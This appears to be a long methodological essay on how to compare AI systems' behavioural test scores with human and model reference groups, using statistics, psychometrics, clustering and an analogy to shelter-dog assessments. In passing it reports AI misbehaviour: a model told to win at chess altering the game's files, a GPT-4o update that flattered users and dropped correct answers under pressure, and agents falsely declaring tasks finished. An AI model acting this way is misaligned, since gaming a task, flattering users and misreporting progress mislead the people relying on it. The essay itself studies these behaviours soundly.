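| How the team treats the 20 systems | Test value | p | Score needed for p < 0.05 |
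|---|---|---|---|
| As giving the exact mean and standard deviation | 2.00 | 0.046 | 0.635 |
| As 20 independent systems | 1.95 | 0.066 | 0.657 |
| As about seven independent systems | 1.87 | 0.11 | 0.714 |

The reference group may include systems related to the new one. If four of the group's 20 systems are earlier versions of it, they pull the average towards its result and make it look more ordinary than it is. The team should compare the new system with related and unrelated systems separately.

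*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that models of the same family cluster. The researchers had language models play 100 characters, each from a short description, and answer statements from the MMPI-2, a clinical questionnaire, in each role. On a map that places similar answer profiles close together, models of one family mostly ended up near one another. The instruction-trained versions of LLaMA-3 and LLaMA-3.1 were neighbours but were far from the versions without that training, so later training can move a model away from its base. The evidence is only visual. The map was made with t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, and the paper reports no statistic for the clustering, so a team can't take a value for ρ from the map.

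Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite findings that models from different providers give the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. They then tested whether ordinary text can show in advance which models will do this. Let C be the length of a text after compression. The distance between two models' answers x and y is

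(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)},

where xy is one answer followed by the other. If the answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 850 together, they share little structure and the distance is 0.90. If they compress to 600 together, it is 0.40. Tieman and Markou repeat the calculation with the bytes of each answer shuffled, and remove whatever the shuffled versions predict. This takes out the effects of length and of how often each byte occurs.

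They calculated this measure for 38 models from answers to 100 open-ended prompts. On all ten benchmarks they examined, pairs of models that were further apart on the measure shared fewer wrong answers, after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. A team could use the measure to choose more varied reference systems, but it may work less well for dispositions, because wrong answers are a matter of ability.

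Tieman and Markou also had to allow for dependence in their own statistics, because each model appears in 37 of the 703 pairs. To estimate the margin of error, they repeatedly drew random sets of models rather than pairs. A team whose reference systems are related can similarly draw whole families of systems.

### How biologists correct for shared ancestry

Biologists who compare species face the same difficulty. As *Stochastic models in phylogenetic comparative methods* (2024) explains, closely related species tend to have similar traits because of their common history, so they aren't independent observations. The usual correction uses a family tree whose branch lengths represent the amount of change. If a trait drifts at random along the branches, the expected covariance of two species is proportional to the length of the path they share. The analysis then gives less weight to species that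 largely duplicate one another's information.

Correcting for the correlation between related AI systems could change a reference group's average considerably. Suppose four related models each accept 60% of false premises and one unrelated model accepts 30%. The plain average is 54%. If the correlation among the four is 0.6, the correction gives them a combined weight of only about 1.4 times that of the single model, and the average falls to 48%.

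Linguists use the method too, since languages also descend from common ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a simpler alternative, which gives each language family its own term in the statistical model, but notes that this captures only part of the dependence between languages. Spanish and Russian belong to the same family, but Spanish is much closer to Portuguese. Similarly, a single term for all LLaMA models would miss how close LLaMA-3 is to LLaMA-3.1.

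*PhyloLM* (2024) infers a family tree for language models, but no published study seems to have used such a tree to correct a comparison of their behaviour. A tree may also describe models less well than it describes animals, because a model may have ancestors on many branches. Developers can merge the weights of two models, or train one model on the output of several others.

### Averages, spreads and patterns

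Besides comparing a system's score with the average for people, a team can also check whether the system's behaviour varies as much as theirs and whether the same conditions raise and lower it. Suppose people abandon 10% of their correct answers after a polite objection and 30% after an appeal to authority. A system that abandons 30% after the polite objection and 10% after the appeal to authority has the same average, 20%, but the opposite pattern.

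*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) examined all three aspects with a verbal fluency task. The researchers had recordings of 106 people who were each given one minute to name words beginning with F. They then prompted each of 34 models 106 times, once to play each person. They ran some models with different reasoning settings, making 45 configurations in all.

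The people produced 16.9 correct words on average, and 33 of the configurations typically produced a number of words within 10% of the person's own. This agreement is mostly due to the prompts, which gave the person's age, education and number of correct words. The number was included because the models had produced far too many words in a pilot without it. Twelve configurations still produced too many, and GPT-4 Turbo was off by 57 words on average.

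The models varied much less than the people. In about 1,790 answers, the people used 476 different words, 201 of which came from only one person. Their most frequent word, "fun", came from 34 of the 106 people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most varied of the 21 configurations that kept closely to the required number of words. It used 226 different words in almost as many answers as the people gave, and 73 of those words occurred in only one session. Several newer models used fewer than 100 different words.

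A single model playing 106 people can draw only on its own knowledge, so Qiu and colleagues also assembled groups in which a randomly chosen model played each person. Across 1,000 such groups, the average group used 179 different words, and none used more than 214. Mixing models didn't help because they used largely the same words. On average, 74% of the smaller vocabulary in a pair of models also appeared in the larger one, and the figure was 90% for pairs of Anthropic models. This overlap is further evidence that models in a reference group aren't independent.

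People gave common words more often than rare ones (r = 0.55), and so did Claude 3.7 Sonnet (r = 0.54). Both also favoured words that children learn early. But they differed in which words occurred together in one person's or one session's answers. Across the 197 words that both used, people's co-occurrences and Claude's had a correlation of only 0.22. The difference may be partly because people spoke for one minute, whereas Claude typed a list of prescribed length.

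### Patterns in classic experiments

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests patterns more directly. It rebuilds ten psychological experiments as web pages, which agents operate with clicks and keypresses much as online participants would. For each experiment it lists effects that people reliably show, 39 in all, and tests for each one in the data from every session. Four inexpensive models did each experiment ten times.

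Fernandez and colleagues divide the effects into capacities and biases. A capacity is an effect that good performance also produces, such as judging the direction of moving dots more accurately when more of them move together. A bias is either a departure from the best strategy or a preference for which no strategy is best. In one experiment, the agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players earn more over time if they cooperate. Its opponent copies the agent's last move. Cooperating after the opponent has cooperated is a capacity, because it earns the most in all rounds but the last. Retaliating after a defection is a bias, because it costs money.

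Fernandez and colleagues found that agents showed capacity effects in 31% of the cases with enough data to test for them, and bias effects in 66%. For example, agents preferred to save more lives in moral dilemmas in every testable session, but none of 25 sessions showed better-than-chance recognition of pictures the agent had seen before. Current agents of this price class therefore reproduce human preferences more readily than human skills, and an average over all effects would hide this difference.

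Some of the capacities were missing because of the interface. The agents saw the page as screenshots, and a single screenshot of moving dots doesn't show movement. Response times mainly reflected how long the model took to process each picture. Excluding the response-time effects raises the capacity figure from 31% to 36%. Only 167 of 400 sessions passed every completion check, and most of the others failed because the agent declared the experiment finished before it was.

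No people have taken these versions of the experiments, so there is no human figure to compare with either percentage. An effect counts as shown only if it is statistically significant within a single session. Many people who have the effect might not show it in so few trials, so the agents' 31% can't be compared with an assumed human score of 100%. The result also depends on which models were tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model that did each experiment once, scored 0.66 on the effects overall, compared with 0.49 for the four cheaper models and 0.18 for a program that pressed random keys.

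CogArena scores accuracy against human figures, most of them from participants in the original studies. It converts each measure into Φ((x − μ)/σ), where μ and σ are the human mean and standard deviation and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given z-score. It then averages these values, which, like averaging percentiles, can understate a large lead. An agent that equals the human mean on one measure and exceeds it by three standard deviations on another gets 0.50 and 0.999. The average, 0.75, corresponds to only 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, although the agent's average lead is 1.5.

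### Whether the test measures the same thing in both groups

A difference between averages is also hard to interpret if the items work differently in people and models. Schools have long had a related problem, because two pupils can get the same number of questions right even if one had harder questions. The usual solution is item response theory, which Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025) applied to four long-superseded models in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*. They used 88 mathematics questions from the 2011 round of TIMSS, the school survey that also supplied questions for Romero and colleagues' human-referenced scales. The human groups were random samples of eighth-graders from 56 countries and regions, typically about 4,000 from each.

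For multiple-choice questions, the chance of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−1.7a(θ − b))).

As in the simpler formula for ability tests, θ stands for ability, b for difficulty and a for steepness. The new term c is the chance that a very weak test-taker guesses correctly, and 1.7 is a conventional scaling factor. If a is 1 and c is 0.25, a pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success, and a pupil whose ability is two units above the difficulty has a 98% chance. The values of a, b and c come from the pupils' answers. Fang and colleagues used them to find the θ that best fits each model's pattern of right and wrong answers.

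GPT-4V answered a significantly higher percentage of questions correctly than South Korea, the highest-scoring human group (t = 3.19, p < 0.01). When scored with item response theory, GPT-4V still came first, but its lead was no longer significant (t = 1.25, p = 0.24). Some human groups also changed rank, and Hungary fell five places. Fang and colleagues expect the two scoring methods to differ more on ordinary benchmarks, because TIMSS selects its questions carefully, which makes the simple percentage unusually trustworthy.

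This method takes the values for each question from pupils and applies them to models. A model might solve an equation that most pupils find hard but misread a bar chart that they find easy. Its answers would not fit the curves, and a single θ would describe the model badly. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether tests validated only on people are valid for models, but consider them better than tests that nobody has validated.

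Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance. It holds if test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues explain it with a linear model of the answer to item i:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i.

Here ξ is the trait, ε_i is noise, α_i is the item's starting level, and λ_i is the item's loading, or how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If the loadings are equal in people and models but the starting levels are not, researchers can still study what the trait correlates with in each group, but they can't compare the groups' averages. For example, a habit of agreeing with every statement raises α_i for models, so their average score would be higher than people's even if both had the same level of the trait.

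Sühr and colleagues work through one item from a personality questionnaire, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. They conclude that the item can't measure GPT-4's personality.

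That conclusion is reasonable for GPT-4, but the human loading describes differences between people, while GPT-4's describes differences between repeated runs of one model. Eighteen of the 60 items had to be left out because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. If a model has a fixed disposition, its runs will differ mainly by chance, and there is no reason to expect chance differences to follow the five personality dimensions. To find out whether models differ along these dimensions, researchers would have to test many models, preferably unrelated ones.

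### Human questionnaires given to models

Most other tests have had similar results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises several of them. A 2023 study by members of Sühr's group found that three language models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and that the five personality dimensions did not emerge from their answers. A 2025 factor analysis of models' answers also failed to recover the five dimensions. Another 2025 study found that models refused about 30% of standard items and that translating an item changed scores by 5% to 20%. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) concludes that the way the profiles are measured largely produces them.

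Rewording the questions also affects models more than people. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) tested people and four models on the classic and reworded versions of two well-known questionnaires. The people's results hardly changed, while the models' results were less consistent.

Vasiliuk and colleagues disagree, at least about the MMPI-2. For most of the models they tested, answers to the items within each scale were about as consistent with one another as people's answers are, with a Cronbach's alpha (the usual measure of this consistency) of around 0.8. Telling a large instruction-trained model that it had a strong form of a trait moved its score in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time.

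A high alpha doesn't show that a scale has the same structure in models as in people, because a habit of agreeing can itself make the items correlate. The models' response to instructions shows that they understand how the statements relate to the trait, but a test-taker can understand a statement about depression without being depressed. Vasiliuk and colleagues also had to replace the human norms because the average scores of people and models were too different. They calculated scores as 50 + 10z, where z is based on the mean and standard deviation of 41 language models. A depression score of 60 is therefore high for a language model, but how it compares with people's scores is unknown.

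Behavioural tests need the same check as questionnaires. Before adding up the results of a pressure test, a team could compare how often each kind of objection works on people and on systems. If an appeal to authority is the most effective objection against people and the least effective against systems, the two totals probably don't measure the same disposition.

### Many comparisons

A battery yields many scores, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If a system is ordinary on 20 independent traits, the probability that at least one will differ significantly from the reference group at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. In the false-premise example with 20 independent reference systems, the new system would then have to score about 0.83 to count as unusual. A threshold this strict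 would miss many real differences, which is a good reason to name a few main comparisons before the test and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

Fernandez and colleagues don't correct for testing 39 effects. They explain that they chose the effects in advance and report each one separately, and that the random-key program shows what score chance alone produces. This is adequate for judging an overall score, but it gives less protection to a reader who searches the table of models and effects for a striking entry, especially as 60 of the 139 combinations of model and effect passed in some sessions and failed in others.

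### When no difference appears

A non-significant result does not show that two groups are equal. Fang and colleagues infer from p = 0.24 that GPT-4V shares a rank with South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan and has not exceeded human performance. But the data are compatible both with no difference and with a lead for GPT-4V, whose estimated ability was the highest.

To show that two systems are equivalent, a team must first decide how large a difference would matter. Suppose a developer wants to confirm that a new version drops its answers after an objection about as often as the old one, and regards a difference under 5 percentage points as unimportant. On 100 questions each, the old version drops 22% of its answers and the new one 24%. The difference is far from significant (p = 0.74), but its 90% confidence interval runs from −8 to +12 points, so the new version could be considerably worse.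 With 2,000 questions each and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −0.2 to +4.2 points. Because that interval lies within the 5-point margin, the developer could call the versions equivalent on this measure. Statisticians use a 90% interval because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

Even when a system's average matches that of a human reference group, the comparison can be misleading. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on a five-point personality questionnaire tend to lie near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample. If half the items have reversed wording, a system that always chooses 4, "agree a little", gets 4 points for each ordinary item and 2 for each reversed one, which makes an average of 3. That average is typical of a person, although the system gives the same answer to every item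 regardless of what it asks.

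## Assigning systems to behavioural categories

People who choose or approve systems often want a category instead of a position on a scale. A hospital, for example, has to decide whether to let a system answer its telephone, so someone eventually labels a system with a 22% drop rate "yielding". A team can assign such labels by dividing scores at fixed cutoffs, grouping systems with a statistical method, or asking an expert to judge each case.

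### Cutoffs on a score

The simplest method takes a trait score and one or more cutoffs and produces a letter or a word. The Model Temperament Index (MTI) converts its four scores into a four-letter code in this way. Jeong uses these cutoffs, with a dash for models in the middle band:

| Disposition | High | Middle (dash) | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | F (fluid), above 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 | A (anchored), below 0.20 |
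| Compliance | G (guided), above 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.60 | I (independent), below 0.30 |
| Sociality | C (connected), above 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.25 | S (solitary), below 0.15 |
| Resilience | T (tough), above 0.70 | none | B (brittle), 0.70 or less |

The compliance score is the share of conversations in which the model gave up its opinion. Applying the cutoffs to the published scores gives the codes in the last column below. The codes for mistral, qwen3, gemma2, phi4-mini and smollm2 differ from those Jeong printed.

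| Model | Reactivity | Compliance | Sociality | Resilience | Printed code | Code from the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.1 | 0.158 | 0.50 | 0.139 | 0.95 | A–ST | A–ST |
| mistral | 0.353 | 0.70 | 0.182 | 0.95 | FGST | FG–T |
| exaone3.5 | 0.385 | 0.00 | 0.333 | 0.94 | FICT | FICT |
| qwen3 | 0.201 | 0.00 | 0.377 | 0.92 | AICT | –ICT |
| gemma2 | 0.225 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.97 | AGCT | –GCT |
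| phi4-mini | 0.444 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.96 | FIST | FI–T |
| llama3.1-base | 0.564 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.54 | FISB | FISB |
| deepseek-r1 | 0.407 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.75 | F–CT | F–CT |
| gemma3 | 0.114 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.97 | A–CT | A–CT |
| smollm2 | 0.295 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.93 | FGST | –GST |

Jeong may have assigned the ten printed codes before adding the middle bands, because all ten would be right if reactivity and sociality each had a single cutoff at 0.25. Jeong counts eight distinct codes in the text, but the table contains nine. Applying the stated cutoffs gives ten distinct codes, one for each model, so the codes don't group the models.

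This affects one of Jeong's arguments. Jeong takes the code shared by smollm2 (1.7 billion parameters) and mistral (7 billion), FGST, as a sign that the MTI measures disposition and not ability. Under the stated cutoffs, the two models have different codes. But their scores are still fairly close, and both yielded in 70% of conversations, so the scores support the argument better than the codes do.

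Jeong reports that moving the cutoffs by 0.05 would reclassify two or three models. That count may apply to moving the cutoffs for one disposition at a time. Raising all the cutoffs by 0.05 changes four of the recomputed codes, and lowering them all by the same amount changes four others. Only exaone3.5 and gemma3 keep their codes in both cases.

The cutoffs come from gaps between the scores of these same ten models, which Jeong acknowledges is circular. The widest gap on sociality is only 0.06, and an eleventh model could easily fall into it. To avoid this, a team can take its cutoffs from one set of systems and apply them to another, or base them on the intended use, as with the hospital that tolerates a drop rate of 5%.

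Chance can also move a system across a cutoff. The compliance rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that Jeong ran ten conversations per model. A model that would give in on 65% of all the questions Jeong might have asked belongs in the "guided" category, but ten randomly chosen questions would put it there only 51% of the time.

A system's category also depends on how the score is defined. Jeong's scoring rules average two measures of reactivity, the change in an answer's keywords and the change in its length, but the published scores equal the change in length alone. If the average were used with the same cutoffs, llama3.1-base would be the only one of the ten models classified as fluid.

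### Letting the data form the groups

Clustering groups together systems that have similar results on several measurements, without using cutoffs. In k-means, a common method, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centre points among the data. It then assigns each system to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned systems, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

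Latent class analysis instead assumes that each system belongs to one of several hidden classes. It estimates how the members of each class respond and how likely each system is to belong to each class. Suppose 30% of systems belong to a yielding class, whose members each have an 80% chance of giving in on any one of three tests. The rest belong to a steady class, whose members have a 20% chance. A system that gives in on exactly two of the tests then has a 63% chance of belonging to the yielding class. This calculation assumes that, within a class, giving in on one test doesn't change the chance of giving in on another. If two of the tests use the same scripted objection, systems that react to its wording can appear to form a separate class.

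Farhat, Lazebnik and colleagues (2023), in *Digitally-enhanced dog behavioral testing*, used k-means to group dogs by behaviour and checked the groups against outside information. They tested 53 young dogs one at a time in a fenced arena, where an unfamiliar woman sat on a chair and the dog's owner sat in a corner. The woman coughed, ran a hand through her hair and crossed her legs. A program extracted each dog's path from overhead video, and a neural network reduced the path to a shorter description for the clustering.

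The analysis covered 46 of the dogs. The researchers excluded three dogs with poor tracking, one outlier, and three dogs that had kept away from the stranger, a group too small to analyse. Without those last three, the analysis could hardly have found a timid type. The researchers chose the number of clusters, k, with the elbow method, which looks for the point where adding another cluster no longer reduces the spread within clusters by much. This gave two clusters, of 26 and 20 dogs.

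Three experts had also scored the dogs from video. They judged 21 of the 26 dogs in the first cluster to be relaxed, and 13 of the 20 in the second to have reacted excessively towards the stranger, for example by jumping up at her. The clusters matched the experts' judgements for 34 of the 46 dogs, or 74%, compared with 61% if every dog had been called relaxed.

The more independent check was a questionnaire in which owners described their dogs' everyday behaviour. Farhat and colleagues compared the two clusters on eight scales and found a significant difference on one, fear of strangers (p = 0.01). This difference would not be significant after correction for eight comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.006. Surprisingly, the owners reported more fear in the second cluster, although most of its dogs had been too forward with the stranger. Some dogs may well jump up at people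 out of nervousness, but nobody had predicted this result.

Owners aren't a perfect standard either. The *Position Statement on Shelter Dog Behavior Assessments* from the ASPCA, an American animal welfare society, warns that adopters' reports match owners' answers on this questionnaire for only three behaviours, which don't include fear of strangers.

The equivalent check for AI would use ratings from people who know how a system behaves in use and haven't seen its test results. A company could ask the staff who review real conversations to rate how often each system gives way to customers, and then see whether the ratings differ between clusters. A model's answers to a questionnaire would not be independent evidence, and neither would a second test with similar prompts and the same judge.

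Jeong attempts something like this with four of the MTI models, comparing their codes with how they play games. Mistral, which has a G for "guided", cooperated in every round of a trust game even when the other player exploited it, and Jeong counts this as a match. But exaone3.5, which has an I for "independent", also cooperated in every round. Jeong describes the evidence as narrative and after the fact, and writing down predictions before the games would have made this a real test.

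### Types or slices of a scale

K-means returns two groups whenever the analyst asks for two. If a trait follows a normal curve and has no distinct types, the method cuts the curve in the middle. The averages of the two halves are then 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the grouping accounts for 64% of the variance. A large difference between clusters on the measures used to form them is therefore no evidence of types.

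A histogram of scores can have a single peak even when the systems belong to two distinct types. If the types are equally large and their scores are normally distributed, two peaks appear only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

The psychologist Paul Meehl developed a better test. It needs three measures on which the suspected types differ, such as how often a system gives in to objections, accepts false premises and praises bad work. The analyst sorts the systems by the first measure, divides them into slices and calculates the covariance of the other two measures within each slice. If there are two types, and the measures are unrelated within each type, the covariance in a slice is

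p(1 − p)d₁d₂,

where p is the share of one type in the slice and d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the types' averages on the two measures. Slices at either end contain almost only one type, so the covariance there is close to zero. It peaks where the types mix equally. With differences of 40 percentage points on both measures, it is 400 in an evenly mixed slice and 144 in a slice where one type makes up 90%. If a single continuous trait lies behind all three measures, the covariance should stay roughly level from slice to slice.

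A team can also fit two statistical models to the same data, one with classes and one with a continuous trait, and see which better predicts the results of systems left out of the fitting. Both approaches need far more systems than the ten in the MTI study, probably several hundred. The systems also need to be largely unrelated, because a sample drawn mostly from two model families could show two types that are just those families.

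AI researchers, unlike dog researchers, can try to create the missing intermediate cases. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed models to take more or less risk, in steps from one extreme to the other, the measured behaviour mostly shifted to match. If intermediate instructions or training produce intermediate behaviour, a gap between two groups of products reflects what developers have chosen to build, and the next release may fill it.

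### Diagnosis by experts

An expert considers everything known about a single case, then names a condition and gives reasons. In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) proposes a standard format for this, with 13 sections based on medical case reports. The first six cover the system and its settings, the reason for the investigation, what happened, a grade for the evidence, earlier cases with the same model, and the findings. The next three contain the named condition, alternative explanations, and an assessment of the weights, the instructions, how well those two fit together, and the situation. The last four cover treatment, the model's own account of its behaviour, the expected course, and the follow-up.

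Jeong sorts 20 cases into five categories intended to reflect causes, and one case belongs to two categories. RLHF, in the first row, stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. "Core" means the model's weights, and "shell" means mainly the instructions and settings around them.

| Category | Proposed cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
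| RLHF performance artifacts | Training rewards seeming helpful or confident | 7 | An agent never asks what an unclear instruction means |
| Shell-core override | Instructions suppress or reverse the model's default | 4 | Competitive instructions end cooperation in a game |
| Context and memory | The model misjudges what it knows or remembers | 2 | An agent doesn't notice that it has lost context |
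| Core identity and plasticity | Models differ in their built-in tendencies and in how far instructions change them | 3 | A model behaves differently in English and Korean |
| Stress, methodology and boundary conditions | Various | 5 | A model told to win at chess alters the game's files |

There is a good case for a shared vocabulary. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and abandoned correct answers under slight pressure. Jeong points out that people discussed the fault under several names, including sycophancy, alignment failure and reward hacking, which made it hard to compare with similar faults in other models. Medicine had the same difficulty before case reports had a standard form, and doctors later first recognised AIDS from a cluster of such reports. Classifying faults by cause also helps in choosing a repair. Better instructions would help a model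 that invents facts because it is instructed to answer everything, but not one that invents them because its training data contained errors.

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), which introduced this programme, answers the charge of anthropomorphism by arguing that engineers are in the same position as doctors. Neither can see directly what is going wrong inside the system or the patient, so both have to infer it from outward signs and tests. That is a reason to borrow medicine's procedures, but it doesn't justify naming a disease before anyone has found its cause.

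Jeong uses the name Clarification Aversion Syndrome for a condition diagnosed in an autonomous agent. The agent reported that it had received 312 instructions in 30 days, 76 of them ambiguous, and had asked no questions about the ambiguous ones. It carried out 54% of those correctly. According to the diagnosis, the agent avoids questions because its training penalised signs of uncertainty. The evidence for that cause is the agent's own account. An added instruction to ask questions ended the need for rework during a ten-day trial, but it might have done so whatever the cause was. Giving the same ambiguous instructions to a model before and after training on human ratings would test the explanation directly.

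Eight of the 20 cases are this one agent's reports about itself. Eleven rest on partly controlled observation or published accounts, and one on a controlled experiment. No other research group has replicated any of them. Jeong states these limits and adds that the medical terms are only analogies and that several of the agent's conditions may be aspects of a single condition. Jeong also suggests that many conditions may be extreme positions on continuous dimensions rather than separate diseases.

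In the controlled experiment, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Without special instructions, both cooperated in about 95% of rounds. When one copy was instructed to be aggressive and the other to play a solid defence, cooperation fell to about 20%. Only the instructions had changed, so they caused the difference. Even here, the name "Shell-Induced Behavioral Override" suggests that something overrode the model's own disposition, but the model may simply have followed its instructions.

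Experts can also disagree. The three who scored the dogs were unanimous on only 38 of the 50 dogs that had not kept away from the stranger, even though they had just a few simple categories to choose from. M-CARE's diagnoses are much more elaborate. Several people could read the 20 case files with the diagnoses removed and assign their own. Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa but for more than two coders, would then measure how well they agree.

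A language model can assign the categories in place of an expert, but this doesn't make them more informative. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 assign 18 models, including itself, to types based on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a personality test with 16 types. Sixteen of the models fell into just two types. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 were both classed as ESTJ, "The Executive", but they scored 1.00 and 0.25 on resisting false premises, a large difference that the type doesn't show.

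### Base rates

If "yielding" only means a drop rate above 20% on a particular test, only chance error can make the label wrong. But testers who call a system "deceptive" usually mean that it will also deceive people outside the test. How often such a label is wrong depends on the base rate (how common the disposition is among the systems tested).

Suppose 5% of 1,000 systems have a dangerous disposition. A test detects 80% of those that have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those that don't (its specificity).

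| | Has the disposition | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test flags 135 systems and is right about 40 of them, or 30%. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and base rate b, the share of flags that are correct is

sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)).

With a base rate of 50%, the same test would be right in 89% of the cases it flags. A developer can use this figure from another organisation's validation study only if the disposition is about as common among its own systems as in the study.

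A second test of the flagged systems removes most of the false positives if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 32 of the 40 systems that have the disposition and about 10 of the 95 that don't, so 77% of the double flags would be correct. However, requiring both flags would miss 18 of the 50 systems that have the disposition. Repeating the first test would help much less, because a system that misread the scenario once will probably misread it again.

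If a battery flags a system for failing any one of its tests, the chance of a false alarm rises with the number of tests, as it does whenever many comparisons are made.

### The dispute over shelter dogs

Animal shelters have argued about this problem for a decade. Many test dogs before adoption, for instance by touching them with an artificial hand while they eat, and may put down a dog that growls or snaps. Patronek and Bradley (2016), in *No better than flipping a coin*, calculated how often such a result would be right. Patronek was a paid consultant to the National Canine Research Council, and Bradley was an employee.

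The analysis used owner surveys and shelter records to estimate that at most about 16% of the tested dogs would threaten or bite people in a new home. The true figure is probably lower, because shelters usually remove dogs with a known history of biting before the test. No shelter test had well-established error rates, so the analysis used those of instruments that predict crime in humans.

| Assumed accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct positive results |
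|---|---|---|---|
| As for predicting violent offences | 92% | 36% | 22% |
| As for predicting any offence | 41% | 80% | 28% |
| Deliberately optimistic | 85% | 85% | 52% |

The comparison with a coin is misleading, although the arithmetic is right. A coin would flag half of all dogs, and only 16% of those would be dangerous. If 52% of the dogs a test flags are dangerous, those dogs have more than three times the average risk. That is useful to know, but it is a poor reason to kill a flagged dog, which still has a 48% chance of being harmless.

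The paper also cites a study of 330 privately owned dogs which shows that a test can do better than the paper's optimistic case. One cutoff did not count a single aggressive incident as a positive result, and it had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 95%. With a base rate of 16%, about 72% of positive results would then be correct. The stricter cutoff, which counted any aggression, had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 81%, and only 46% of positive results would be correct at the same base rate. The first cutoff therefore gives fewer false alarms but misses more aggressive dogs. However, these dogs lived with their owners, and many had already bitten someone, so the test might do worse with frightened dogs in a shelter.

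It is hard to find out how often shelter tests wrongly fail dogs, because shelters rarely follow up the dogs that fail. In one study that Patronek and Bradley describe, the shelter had put down every dog that failed, so the researchers could only count the mistakes among dogs that had passed. They concluded that measuring a shelter test's sensitivity and specificity was probably impossible. *Abilities of Canine Shelter Behavioral Evaluations and Owner Surrender Profiles to Predict Resource Guarding in Adoptive Homes* later reported both for 139 adopted dogs. This was feasible because the test was for guarding food or toys, which didn't always prevent adoption.

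"False-positive rate" can mean either the share of positive results that are wrong or the share of harmless subjects that test positive. In the example with 1,000 systems, the same 95 errors amount to 70% of the flagged systems but only 10% of the harmless ones. *A label's a label, no matter the dog* cites an average false-positive rate of 63.8% for shelter tests. This fits Patronek and Bradley's calculation if it is the share of positive results that were wrong. If it is the share of harmless dogs that failed, the tests were far less specific than most of Patronek and Bradley's scenarios assume.

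Defenders of testing have replied in two ways. Paterson, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *In defense of canine behavioral assessments in shelters*, accept that the tests predict problem behaviour less well, but argue that they are generally good at predicting sociability and friendliness. One would expect this from the base rates, since friendliness is common and dangerous aggression is rare. In an article from the animal charity Maddie's Fund (2016), a veterinary behaviourist at the charity recommended a narrower use of the tests, in which shelters stop testing obviously friendly dogs and concentrate on those they are unsure about. Testing only these dogs raises the base rate of aggression among those tested, which makes a positive result more trustworthy.

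The two sides are closer than the title's reference to a coin suggests. *Study* (2019), a news item from the American Veterinary Medical Association, reports that a later review led by Patronek called for a moratorium on using these tests as the only basis for deciding a dog's fate. Similarly, Maddie's Fund (2018) reports that the ASPCA wants shelters to rely on several observations over time.

A developer that withholds every flagged system, like a shelter that puts down every dog that fails, does not find out how many of its judgements were wrong. The developer can fix this more easily, by continuing to test flagged systems in a closed environment. It can also follow the advice about doubtful dogs by using a cheap test on every system and an expensive one where the first raises concern.

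### Developer and model family as categories

Customers often judge a system by who made it, much as people judge dogs by breed. In 2022 Morrill and colleagues reported that breed explains about 9% of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs. The standard deviation within breeds is therefore about 95% of that among all dogs (the square root of 0.91). Breeds can differ on average, but knowing only a dog's breed does little to help a buyer predict its behaviour.

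There is no comparable figure for AI developers yet. Calculating one would require splitting the variance in each trait score into variance between developers and variance between models from the same developer. The available results suggest that the split depends on the trait. In the factor scores of Zhao and colleagues, almost all of OpenAI's models were below average on planning, so knowing that a model is from OpenAI helps somewhat in predicting its planning score. On the talkative factor, GPT-4o scored among the highest and the GPT-5 Codex models among the lowest, so an average for OpenAI would describe neither.

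The MTI results also show large differences within model families. Google's gemma2 gave in to the user in every conversation, while gemma3 did so in half. Llama3.1 and its base version share their initial training, but their reactivity scores, 0.158 and 0.564, differ almost as much as any two in the sample.

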